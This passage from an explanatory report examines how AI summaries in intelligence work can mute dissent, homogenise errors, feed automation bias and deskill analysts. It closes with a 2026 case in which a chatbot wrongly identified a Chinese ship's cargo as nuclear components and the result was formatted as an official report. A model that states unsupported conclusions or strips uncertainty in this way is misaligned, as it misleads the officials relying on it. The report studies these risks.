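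Readers can also easily discount an official dissenter, because they know that the unit would have argued the opposite whatever the evidence. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that a person who sincerely disagreed improved a small group's thinking more than one who played devil's advocate. The unit's head seems to have believed his argument, but his readers could not easily tell this paper from the ones he wrote out of duty. They also did not have to reply or say what evidence would change their minds.

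Hanauer and Connell doubt that any amount of staff or other resources would have persuaded leaders so committed to their assumption. Jones and Geist Pinfold, in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, argue that the agencies deferred to assumptions and priorities set by the Prime Minister's Office. If so, a dissenter inside military intelligence was addressing people who had little freedom to agree. Bar-Joseph sees a difference from 1973, when many people in military intelligence warned of danger and its chief ignored them. He told Milshtein, for *50 years and one day* (2026), that most of the directorate was wrong in 2023.

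However, hindsight makes the unit look more reliable. Its job is to contradict assessments, so it must often contradict correct ones. Without a count of its false alarms, nobody can tell whether a reasonable leader should have acted on this warning. The best argument for such a unit is the modest one that its papers should prompt leaders to order a simple check, such as comparing recent exercises with the captured plan.

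Another channel for dissent would not help people who are afraid to use it. In August 2026 the October Council, a group that campaigns for a state inquiry, reported that Israeli personnel still feared raising warnings (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026, *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns*).

### How a summary can mute a minority view

Suppose an analyst in September 2023 had asked a language model to summarize 41 documents on Hamas in 200 words. Forty described calm, payments and work permits, and the other was the sergeant's email. If the summary gave each document equal space, the email would get about five words.

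Yet the forty reports are weak evidence, because Hamas would also have behaved calmly if it was preparing a surprise attack. The exercise that matched the captured plan is much more likely if Hamas was preparing to attack than if it was not, so a good summary would lead with it.

A summary can include a dissent and still obscure it through its wording. Readers need to know that someone disagrees, who it is, and what evidence they have. "Some analysts are more concerned" conveys only the first. Readers can't tell whether those analysts have studied Hamas for years or have just started. "Israeli intelligence assesses that Hamas wants calm" is worse, because it presents a divided organisation as unanimous.

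A dissent is also more likely to be lost the more times a report is summarized on its way up. If, hypothetically, each summary has an 80% chance of keeping a dissent, the chance that it survives three rounds is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Once a dissent is dropped, people who read only the later versions can't restore it. Human editors drop dissents too, as the October 2023 briefings show, but a service that adds a machine summary at each stage creates more opportunities to lose them.

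### When every agency uses the same model

Separate agencies are a safeguard only if they make different mistakes. There is some evidence, though not from intelligence work, that AI assistance makes people's writing more alike. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the assisted stories more creative, but those stories resembled each other more than the unassisted ones did.

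*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2024) found a similar effect in argumentative essays. A model tuned with human feedback made different people's essays more alike, but an untuned model did not. Most of the similarity came from the model's text, and the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither involved trained analysts working with classified evidence. Still, they suggest that the risk grows as the model writes a larger share of the text.

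Buying from several companies, as the CIA plans to do, may only partly solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

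A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose three agencies each have to notice the same crucial report. Let *p* be the chance that an agency misses it, and let *c* be the share of cases in which all three succeed or fail together because they think alike or use the same tool. In the rest, they succeed or fail independently. The chance that all three miss the report is *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *p*³.

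| Who condenses the reports | Chance that one agency misses the report (*p*) | Share of cases with a common outcome (*c*) | Chance that all three miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts who work independently | 20% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Analysts who share an assumption | 20% | 50% | 10.4% |
| One model for all three agencies | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Three models with similar weaknesses | 10% | 50% | about 5% |

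These figures are invented, but they show why the answer depends on which analysts the model replaces. A shared model that makes half as many errors as independent analysts would still be about twelve times as likely as they are to leave the whole government uninformed. It would do no worse than analysts who already think alike. Israel's military intelligence in 2023 looks more like this like-minded group, so a model might have reduced the diversity of its views only slightly. The State Department's analysts in 2002 were closer to the independent group.

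In the experiment where specialists mostly followed an AI agent's randomly chosen options, the agent pushed different people in different directions. A standard tool poses a further risk because it would probably push most of an agency's analysts the same way.

### Can a model be told to look for dissent?

Defenders of machine summaries reasonably reply that a user can ask for the minority view. Models preserved conflicting historical accounts better when researchers explicitly told them to. An agency could build this instruction into its tool, so that every summary included the strongest disagreement in the file, who held it and which documents supported it.

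A model also has some advantages over the people who failed in 2023. No colonel can threaten it with a court martial, and it can give a warning the same weight whether it comes from a general or a 20-year-old conscript. Current models are also well suited to comparing a stream of exercise reports with a captured plan, which people find tedious. If someone had given a model both and asked for similarities, it might well have produced the warning that the junior analysts struggled to get across.

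Any search for dissent depends on access to the relevant documents and on whether people feel safe enough to disagree on the record. A model can't find a dissent in an email it isn't allowed to read or in border reports that nobody entered into a database, and it can't report an objection that an analyst was too frightened to write down.

If every summary must end with a minority view, readers may learn to skip it, much as Israeli leaders could discount a unit whose job was to disagree. A model might even exaggerate a weak objection to meet the requirement. It would be better to let the tool report that it found no serious disagreement and to have it list the collections it searched, so that readers could tell whether the sources agreed or one had been switched off.

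### The CIA's retractions of February 2026

Leaders can also remove analysis after it is published. On 20 February 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe ordered 19 of the agency's products retracted or substantially revised. The CIA (2026) said they fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, had selected them from a decade of reports, and an internal review led by deputy director Michael Ellis agreed. The board looked at about 300 products, and the agency retracted 17 and revised two, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Hoodline's *D.C. Spy Shake-Up as CIA Yanks 17 Biased Reports After Probe* (2026).

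The CIA released redacted versions of three of the retracted reports. They covered pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic (2020), and women's role in recruiting white violent extremists (2021). *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (Lyngaas, 2026) points out that they date from the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations, respectively.

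There is a reasonable case for such a review. Directive 203 requires analysis to be independent of politics, and if a service never withdraws faulty work, that work can mislead later readers, as the uncorrected reports on Iraq's weapons did. The selection also included work from outside the other party's time in office, and releasing examples let outsiders examine them.

Several former officials told reporters that the products reflected the priorities of past administrations, not poor tradecraft. A former intelligence official reached the same conclusion in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, objected in his statement *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026) that intelligence professionals should make such judgments.

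In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, Stabile (2026) questions the board's neutrality. Its members include Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman who had disputed the agencies' findings on interference in the 2016 election. Stabile also defends the 2021 report's record, citing the 30-year prison sentence that an American woman received in 2025 after spreading propaganda for a white supremacist network.

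These arguments leave the main question open. Analysts are supposed to write about what their readers need, so choosing a subject because an administration cares about it is normal. Bending the evidence to suit that administration would be a fault, but the CIA did not specify in its statement which standard each product broke, and 16 of the 19 remain secret. Nor does a later conviction prove that analysts handled their evidence fairly in 2021. A better test would be to mix the 19 products with similar ones that the board had passed, and have experienced reviewers of different political views grade them all without knowing which were which.

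The effect on analysts may matter more than what happened to the 19 reports. In May 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the two top officials of the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments. Stabile notes that the dismissals followed an assessment that reportedly contradicted the administration's account of links between Venezuela's government and a criminal gang. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues that dismissals and the loss of security clearances are teaching analysts to stay silent. Ratcliffe describes his own action as a defence of objectivity. But if analysts have understood it as Curlee argues, some disagreements will never appear in a document that a model could summarise.

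Retracting a report can also remove its view from later AI summaries. The agency removed or updated some of the disputed products in its database, according to Hoodline. A summarising tool that searches the database cannot find a removed report, and its summaries will not show that the report existed. A service wants this result for a fabricator's reports, but if it removed a sound report because a leader disliked it, every later summary would omit that minority view. A visible notice of each retraction, with the reason, would let readers tell the two cases apart.

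### Software that checks drafts against the standards

The CIA plans AI coworkers that would compare analysts' drafts with tradecraft standards. Some standards, such as using the official probability words, are easy to turn into instructions for software. The requirement that analysis be "independent of political consideration" is much harder, and somebody has to decide what the tool should look for.

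One version of the tool might flag any claim without a source, while another might flag any draft that dwells on gender or race. The second would probably flag all three reports that the CIA released, however well sourced they were. A later administration could have the tool flag drafts that dwell on immigration or crime. Either administration could say its version enforces objectivity, and staff could rewrite the tool's instructions in an afternoon without changing Directive 203, which is public.

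A leader who wants human reviewers to apply a slanted standard has to persuade many of them, and some will object or go to the ombuds. A tool given the same standard applies it to every draft at once. It may also flag a sentence before any colleague has seen the text. If the analyst then rewords the sentence, there is no disagreement for anyone to record. There is no public evidence that the CIA has used software this way.

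Automated checking could also make political bias easier to catch, because an inspector can read and test a tool's instructions but not a reviewer's private leanings. The inspector could take a draft on left-wing extremists, change only the group's politics and the matching details, and run both versions. If the tool flags one and passes the other, its standard is not neutral. The test works under any administration, as long as the inspector does not answer to the people who wrote the instructions.

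## Do analysts and decision-makers check what a summary tells them?

Source trails, hypothesis matrices and records of dissent help only if someone uses them. An analyst with a machine summary of the six missile reports could open all six in a few minutes and find the cancelled fuel delivery. But the analyst has to think the check is worth doing, and there is little reason to think so when the tool is usually right.

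### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output uncritically. The closely related automation complacency means monitoring a machine less closely than the situation requires. Researchers mostly studied the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the work on both and explained them in terms of attention. Both arise when several tasks compete for a person's attention. Both affect experts as well as beginners, and simple practice or training does not eliminate either.

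On this account, an analyst with forty unread cables and a briefing at seven skips checking a summary that looks fine for reasons other than laziness. The check would take ten minutes from work that visibly needs doing, and skipping it has no immediate consequences.

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which people act on a machine's incorrect output, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine didn't alert them to a problem. A reader makes an error of commission by believing that the maintenance is "consistent with launch preparations" and an error of omission by never asking about fuel because the summary doesn't mention it.

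*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Users who regularly see a tool make mistakes remember to check it.

*LLM or Human?* (2026) suggests that analysts also can't rely on style to show which texts need a closer look. Readers in the study tried to tell whether a person, a model, or a person with a model's help had written a research abstract. They did no better than chance, although they were moderately confident, and they correctly labelled the fully AI-written abstracts only 3 times out of 33. The study did not ask them to find errors.

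Checking also uses up the time that the summary was supposed to save. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three AI tools on questions about source documents for news reporting. ChatGPT and Gemini made unsupported statements in 40% of their answers, and Google's NotebookLM, which is built around citing documents, did so in 13%. These rates come from only 40 answers by older models, and current ones would probably do better. But as the paper warns, a tool may still save no time if every answer needs checking against the documents.

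### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose a service produces 1,000 machine summaries, 20 of which are seriously wrong. If its readers catch 60% of the bad ones, they miss 8. The service then buys a better model that makes half as many serious errors. If readers come to trust it and catch only 20% of the 10 bad summaries, they still miss 8.

| | Old model | Better model, same checking | Better model, less checking |
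|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously wrong summaries per 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Share that readers catch | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Errors missed | 8 | 4 | 8 |

In general, if *e* is the error rate and *c* the share of errors that readers catch, the number missed per 1,000 summaries is 1,000 × *e* × (1 − *c*). If a better model halves *e* but (1 − *c*) doubles, readers miss as many errors as before. Careful readers therefore have the most to lose from checking less. If they catch 90% of errors, a fall to 80% cancels the whole benefit of the better model. If readers catch fewer than half to begin with, the better model helps even if they stop checking altogether, so an office that hardly checks anything should buy the most accurate tool it can get.

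Readers can easily misjudge the improvement, because they only know about the errors they catch. In the example, those fall from 12 to 2 per 1,000 summaries, so the new model appears six times as reliable as the old one when it is only twice as reliable. An analyst who reads ten summaries a day would find a serious error about every eight working days with the old model and every fifty with the new one. After ten weeks without finding an error, many people would check even less.

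Readers can also catch a smaller share of errors without becoming less careful. Fabrications are easier to spot than omissions, so if developers mainly eliminate fabrications, the remaining errors will be harder to find.

Some reduction in checking is sensible. If a thorough check takes 15 minutes and always catches serious errors, finding one takes an average of 12.5 hours when 2% of summaries contain one, and 25 hours when 1% do. That may be too much time for a digest of routine press coverage. It is little time for a report that could start a military operation, but people may cut back on checking those reports too.

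All these figures are invented, but research on other kinds of automation has found a similar trade-off. According to a NASA lecture, more automation brings greater benefits when the system works and greater problems when it fails, partly because people lose track of the situation. A summary that entirely replaces the reports saves the most time but makes errors hardest for the reader to notice.

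### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simple military task. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary by looking at the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. The survey took place in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

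After five practice rounds with feedback, each person classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the picture obscured. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

In the survey, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore turn an analyst who distrusts AI into one who trusts it too much. However, the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through training. It also included few experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of its factual questions about AI correctly.

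In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. On the easier aircraft, where participants could work out the answer from the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians changed theirs almost equally often for both.

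This is encouraging for services that train their staff, and it seems to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's view that simple training is not enough. But the cadets were better at the task from the start. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians, who could have got about 50% by guessing. People who can do a task well need advice less, and a statistical adjustment may not fully account for that. The cadets were also volunteers, and they took the test three years after the civilians. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't prove that training made the difference.

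Their paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is weak evidence of widespread distrust, because it almost certainly includes people whose first answer already matched the advice, so they had nothing to change.

Distrusting accurate information can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system. An intelligence service that scared its analysts away from good summaries would also make mistakes.

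### The disappearing "I don't know"

Analysts often have to report that the evidence doesn't settle a question. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this effect in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants could always decline to answer the difficult questions they were given. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice would be wrong.

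When AI was available, almost nobody declined to answer. Participants attempted more questions than people without AI but were right only about a third as often, and their confidence nearly doubled. The pattern was the same whether they asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. This matters for any service that puts a digest above every incoming report, because analysts see the digest without asking for it.

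Participants did somewhat better when the researchers used money to reward accuracy and penalise mistakes. They sought and followed the AI's advice less, answered more accurately and more often declined to answer, though still far less often than people who had no AI.

The experiments used deliberately wrong advice, so they don't show that AI makes people less accurate overall. If the advice had usually been right, the same deference would have raised their scores. The effect on how often people answer "I don't know" is more troubling for intelligence work. An analyst who would have reported low confidence after reading six conflicting reports may feel able to give an answer after reading one clear summary. If that answer turns out to be right, probably nobody will notice that the evidence didn't justify it.

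Marcoccia and colleagues tested answers to questions, and people may treat a summary differently. They might be more sceptical of it because they know it leaves things out, or less sceptical because it appears to describe the evidence without arguing for anything.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 uses of generative AI at work. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in their own abilities. These self-reports can't establish cause. Someone may have trusted the AI and thought less because the task was easy.

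### Would trained analysts do better?

Serving intelligence analysts have some advantages over the people in these studies. They know their subjects, supervisors review their work, and a serious mistake can damage their careers. Marcoccia and colleagues' results suggest that such consequences would make analysts more careful but would not solve the problem.

Expertise may help less than one would hope. The specialists in cause and effect mostly followed options that an AI agent had chosen at random. Their questions had more than one defensible answer, as analysts' questions usually do. A cadet can look at an aircraft's tail and see that the advice is wrong, but a file on Iran's intentions contains no evidence that settles the question as clearly.

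Analysts also get less feedback than the cadets, who were told immediately during practice whether they were right. An analyst may wait years to find out, or never find out, and so has fewer chances to learn when to trust a tool. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, points out that the usual grounds for trusting a system, such as validation and past performance, help least when it predicts events or assesses an enemy's intentions. Even the outcome may not show whether that trust was justified, because a failed plan could have been the best one available and a successful plan could have rested on a spurious correlation.

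Time pressure differs too. Ten seconds per aircraft is much less time than most analysts get for a summary, but looking at a picture is much quicker than opening forty reports.

A more basic limitation of the aircraft test is that it could not measure errors of omission, because participants never had to notice that the adviser had left something out. Models working on long files leave out more than they make up, so the 8% figure covers the less common problem.

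The direction of these findings probably carries over to analysts, since it recurs across experts and beginners and across very different tasks. The percentages do not carry over, so a service would have to test its own staff on its own kind of reports to learn how often they accept a bad summary.

### Loss of skill

People who stop checking may eventually get worse at it. In 2024, *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* warned that AI could reduce analysts' ability to think for themselves, becoming "less of a prosthetic and more of a crutch". This is a prediction, and measurements of the effect have to come from medicine.

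Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

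A fall of six percentage points within a few months is large. But the study was not a randomised trial, so the patients in the two periods may have differed, or a heavier workload may have made the doctors less thorough. The margin of error is also wide enough that the true fall could be under two points.

Even if the AI did cause the decline, a hospital could avoid most of the harm by keeping it on. An intelligence service can't count on always having its AI available, because networks fail in a crisis and a political dispute can remove a supplier, as happened when the president ordered Anthropic's products phased out. Analysts also need their own skills to check the tool while it is running.

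The medical result applies more directly to triage than to writing. The doctors were scanning video for something rare, with software that flagged likely cases, much as an analyst scans a queue of cables. Judging whether an agent has a reason to lie is a different skill, and it may fade at a different rate.

The doctors were also experienced, so the study concerns the loss of existing skills. Junior analysts risk never acquiring them. An analyst who condenses the six missile reports by hand has to decide whether the first three describe one source or three, what the cloud in the satellite image means, and whether the cancelled fuel matters more than the agent's account. Editing a finished summary doesn't require these decisions, so a junior analyst who works that way may learn to write clearly about missile tests without learning to recognize when the evidence for one is thin.

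If so, readers will catch a smaller share of errors, and taking more care won't fix that. With the original model in the arithmetic above, a drop in the share caught from 60% to 40% would raise missed errors from 8 to 12 per 1,000. The model's error rate would have to fall by a third to make up for the lost skill.

There is also a good case for AI summaries. Much summarising is drudgery, and an analyst probably learns little from writing the hundredth digest of the same newspaper. A model could also improve training. A junior analyst could write a summary, compare it with the model's, and go back to the reports wherever the two differ, which would provide more feedback than a busy supervisor can give. But this works only if managers set aside some of the saved time for training. A service that adopts the tool to produce more reports with the same staff will be tempted to use all of that time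 for output.

### Pressure from the platform

Edmondson's argument that digital platforms reward speed and legibility also explains how careful analysts could end up checking less without anyone intending it. Edmondson describes these pressures as structural "selection effects" that make it harder to sustain deep understanding and epistemic restraint (roughly, not claiming more than one knows).

An invented example shows how such selection could work. One analyst publishes six crisp items a week from machine summaries. A colleague who reads the original reports publishes three, and sometimes concludes that the evidence doesn't settle the question. If managers look at a dashboard that counts items and readers, the first analyst will seem twice as productive. New recruits will see that analyst praised and promoted, and will copy the same habits.

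This goes beyond the problem of attention that Parasuraman and Manzey described. Even if a service taught every analyst about automation bias, checking could still decline because analysts who check would fall behind. Edmondson wants analysts to decide openly how to approach a task, so that the platform doesn't determine it for them.

The argument is plausible, and a service could test it by comparing how often analysts open their sources with how quickly they are promoted. Slower work is not always better, as Schlickenmaier's warning about obsolescence shows. But customers can see how fast an assessment arrives and usually can't see how well anyone checked it.

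### What leaders can check

Leaders are less able than analysts to check a summary because, as Martin describes, they delegate the interpretation of information as well as its collection. Ministers rely on an intelligence service largely because they cannot interpret intercepts and satellite images themselves, so they cannot use that material to check the service's assessments.

The minister trusts the analyst to have made sense of the reports, but the analyst may have relied on a model's summaries for part of that work. Both can be acting reasonably. The minister assumes that a professional has read the evidence, and the analyst assumes that a tool with a good record has condensed it fairly, yet nobody may have read the report that matters.

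More layers of review add little beyond reassurance if every reviewer reads the same summary and none opens the reports it summarizes. The reviewers may all miss the same omission, as may agencies that share one model.

Leaders sometimes question what they are told, as Robert McNamara did over the Gulf of Tonkin and Colin Powell's staff did over Iraq. But McNamara's challenge came two days after the supposed attack, and Powell's speech still included claims from the informant Curveball. Military commanders may have far less time to check, as in 2026, when US forces reportedly came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of an AI-written report.

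In a briefing, a leader who cannot open the sources can still ask who has read them, where they disagree, and what would change the conclusion. An analyst who worked from the original reports can usually answer at once, but one who read only the summary may answer just as fluently by repeating it, and the leader will have trouble telling the difference.

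## How did an AI-written report nearly lead US forces to board a Chinese ship?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US military units received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship but called off the operation after officials examined the underlying intelligence and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

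### How strong is the evidence?

CNN had four sources, all unnamed, and they did not all support every detail. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes the passages that attribute each one:

| Detail | CNN's support |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship because of the report | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
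| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and one other |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |

The news sites that repeated the story relied on CNN, as did the members of Congress who wrote to the administration about it. Counting them as confirmation would be circular reporting.

The story also changed slightly as people condensed it, in ways that are minor in a short news article but would matter in an intelligence summary. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, published the next day, credits the analyst with discovering the problem, whereas CNN credits officials who looked into the analyst's report. It also attributes the detail about aircraft to "the two other sources", which makes CNN's three sources for the two details about the operation look like four.

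Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, according to a shipping news site's article, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). Four sources make the outline credible. The finer details are less certain, and anonymous sources can have their own motives, such as slowing the military's adoption of AI or blaming a chatbot for a colleague's carelessness.

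### From the manifest to a conclusion

The episode began when an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, which supports special forces missions in the Indo-Pacific, asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified intercepts and falsely stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

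Under the standard on describing sources, an analyst should first have checked where the claim of a secret cargo came from. A manifest is the shipper's own declaration, and a smuggler would be unlikely to list weapons parts on it. The claim therefore had to come from another source, such as an intercept, or from the model's own inference. Checking would have shown whether a source document existed.

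Accounts of the error differ. CNN's wording, as Slashdot quotes it, is that the chatbot "inaccurately identified" the material. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* goes further and says that the chatbot made up its conclusion. Several different mistakes would fit the first description:

| Possible mistake | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|
| The model misread an item on the manifest | Opening the manifest |
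| The model connected this ship with an intercept about another ship or company | Opening the intercept and comparing names and dates |
| The model treated equipment with civilian uses as weapons parts | Asking a specialist who else buys such equipment |
| The model stated something that no document supported | Asking for the document |

Only the last is strictly a fabrication. The third would be the kind of error of judgment that people also make, as most US intelligence agencies did when they concluded that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges.

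Directive 203 also requires analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgments, which the sentence "The ship is carrying nuclear weapons components" does not do. Suppose, for illustration, that the manifest listed vacuum pumps and an intercept mentioned the buyer. A sound report would have presented both as information, stated the assumption that the buyer worked for a weapons programme, and then judged how likely the pumps were to be for enriching uranium. A commander could then have seen that nobody had observed any weapons components.

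Following the standard on alternatives would have meant considering whether the ship carried ordinary cargo, which is far more common. Suppose that one ship in 1,000 carries nuclear weapons parts, and that a chatbot flags 90% of the ships that do and 1% of those that don't. It would flag about eleven ships wrongly for every one it flagged correctly, so a flagged ship would have only an 8% chance of carrying the parts. That chance depends heavily on why the analyst was looking at the ship. If earlier intelligence had already put it at one in 20, the same flag would raise it to about 83%. These figures are invented, but they show that a chatbot with a low error rate can still be wrong most of the time when it reports something very rare.

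The analyst evidently accepted the answer, which is a typical result of automation bias. It isn't clear whether the analyst was working under a deadline, had training in the tool's limits, or tried to check the answer and failed.

### Why the familiar format mattered

The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Schuler writes that the format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

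Readers normally had some reason to trust a standard report format, because somebody had to find the source references and choose the wording, and often a supervisor had to approve the result. A model can now produce the same headings in seconds, whether or not anybody has done that work. But officers who have read thousands of sound reports in a format will probably keep trusting it for some time.

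NIWC Pacific, a US Navy information warfare centre, has published a short story about this danger. In it, a fleet briefing arrives 13 minutes early with the right credentials and headers and the admiral's voice, but nobody has authorised it. One of the story's lessons is that "trusted formats can be mimicked". The briefing in the story is a deliberate fake, whereas the analyst in the ship case appears to have believed the report, so checking the author's identity would not have helped.

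The analyst's command works mainly in the Indo-Pacific, but the ship was in the Middle East, so the people preparing the operation may have belonged to other units. They might have known nothing about how the analyst worked and had only the document to judge by, which may have made its format more important.

The second use of AI could also have removed any doubt expressed in the first answer. If the chatbot first said that the cargo was "possibly" related to a weapons programme, the formatted report might have left out "possibly", as models often did when summarising clinical documents. The chatbot's first answer is not public, so this may not have happened.

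It would also help to know whether the document looked like raw reporting or finished intelligence. Readers of finished intelligence expect judgments and may ask what supports them, while readers of a raw report are more likely to assume that a collector obtained the information from an agent or an intercept. If a chatbot's inference was formatted as a raw report, its readers would have had less reason to suspect that it was an inference.

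A label might have warned officials that AI had helped write the report. They discovered this only when they examined the report more closely, so either it had no label or they had overlooked it. The rules may not have required one. The White House framework of 2024 was probably still in force, but its warning clause arguably did not apply, because a person had chosen the question and released the result. It is also unclear whether the broader duty in Directive 505 covered a report from a special operations command.

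### The check that worked

Nobody has publicly established whether a supervisor reviewed the report before it went out. A supervisor who read only the text could have clarified a vague phrase or added a missing probability word, but would have needed the manifest and the intercepts to discover that the central claim was false.

The officials who stopped the operation checked the underlying intelligence. Defenders of the military's procedures can reasonably argue that this is how a safeguard should work, because commanders cannot reinvestigate every report and should concentrate on those that could lead to violence. However, according to CNN, the officials found the error only just before the planned operation, so a slightly slower check would have come too late.

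The episode also doesn't show that people would have done better without AI, since American intelligence made a very similar mistake in 1993. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China agreed to a search in a Saudi port, and inspectors found none.

AI may have reduced the number of people who had to be wrong for a false claim to get through. The claim about Iraq's tubes passed through several agencies, some of which objected. In 2026 one analyst apparently used a chatbot to get from a first question to an official-looking report, and no colleague is known to have questioned the claim along the way. If the analyst had needed a specialist in nuclear equipment to interpret the manifest, the specialist might have objected.

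The search of the *Yinhe* also helps in judging the claim that the report "almost started a war". It caused a diplomatic dispute but no fighting, though China had consented to it. An armed boarding during a war in the region would have been more dangerous. The Maritime Executive predicted that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident, which is a safer prediction than war.

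### What is still unknown

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. If the cargo was harmless, such as furniture, the chatbot failed badly. If it was equipment with both civilian and military uses, such as precision machinery, and was bound for Iran, a careful human analyst might also have been suspicious, and the report's main fault would be its certainty.

The chatbot has not been publicly identified, and it could be one of many. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes GenAI.mil, a general tool the Pentagon planned to release to millions of people, and agreements announced in May with eight companies to put their models on classified networks. Units were also changing models. Indo-Pacific Command was adapting in March to the government's ban on Anthropic's tools, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now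 it's working to adjust* (2026). An error by an old or cheap model would reveal little about the best current ones, although it would still show what tools analysts had.

CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive. Nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many errors there were and how many reports analysts wrote with AI. The known cases are also probably unrepresentative. Officials discovered this error because they were about to send armed people onto a ship. A false line about the same cargo in a routine paper on shipping might never have been checked.

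Differences between units make the rate harder to measure. The Jerusalem Post reports that US officials told CNN that parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards. The Pentagon's principles require AI systems to be traceable and reliable, but Schuler, citing CNN, reports that there is no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to an audit by Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office, cited in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

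### The senators' letter and the response

Days after CNN's story, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the new Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), the senators asked both officials to give inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to investigate the aborted operation and a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. They also wanted investigators to look for other serious failures that the government had not disclosed, and to publish more of their findings.

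The request for access came after House Oversight Democrats (2025) protested to Hegseth in November 2025 about an overhaul of the Pentagon inspector general's office, which they saw as a threat to the office's work.

The senators blamed the administration for putting speed ahead of governance, and criticised both the Pentagon's AI strategy and the revocation of National Security Memorandum 25. The strategy dates from January, so it could have contributed, though no public evidence connects it to the episode. The revocation is a less likely cause, because President Trump signed it on 5 June and the false report circulated in the spring. The old rules were probably still in place then and did not prevent it.

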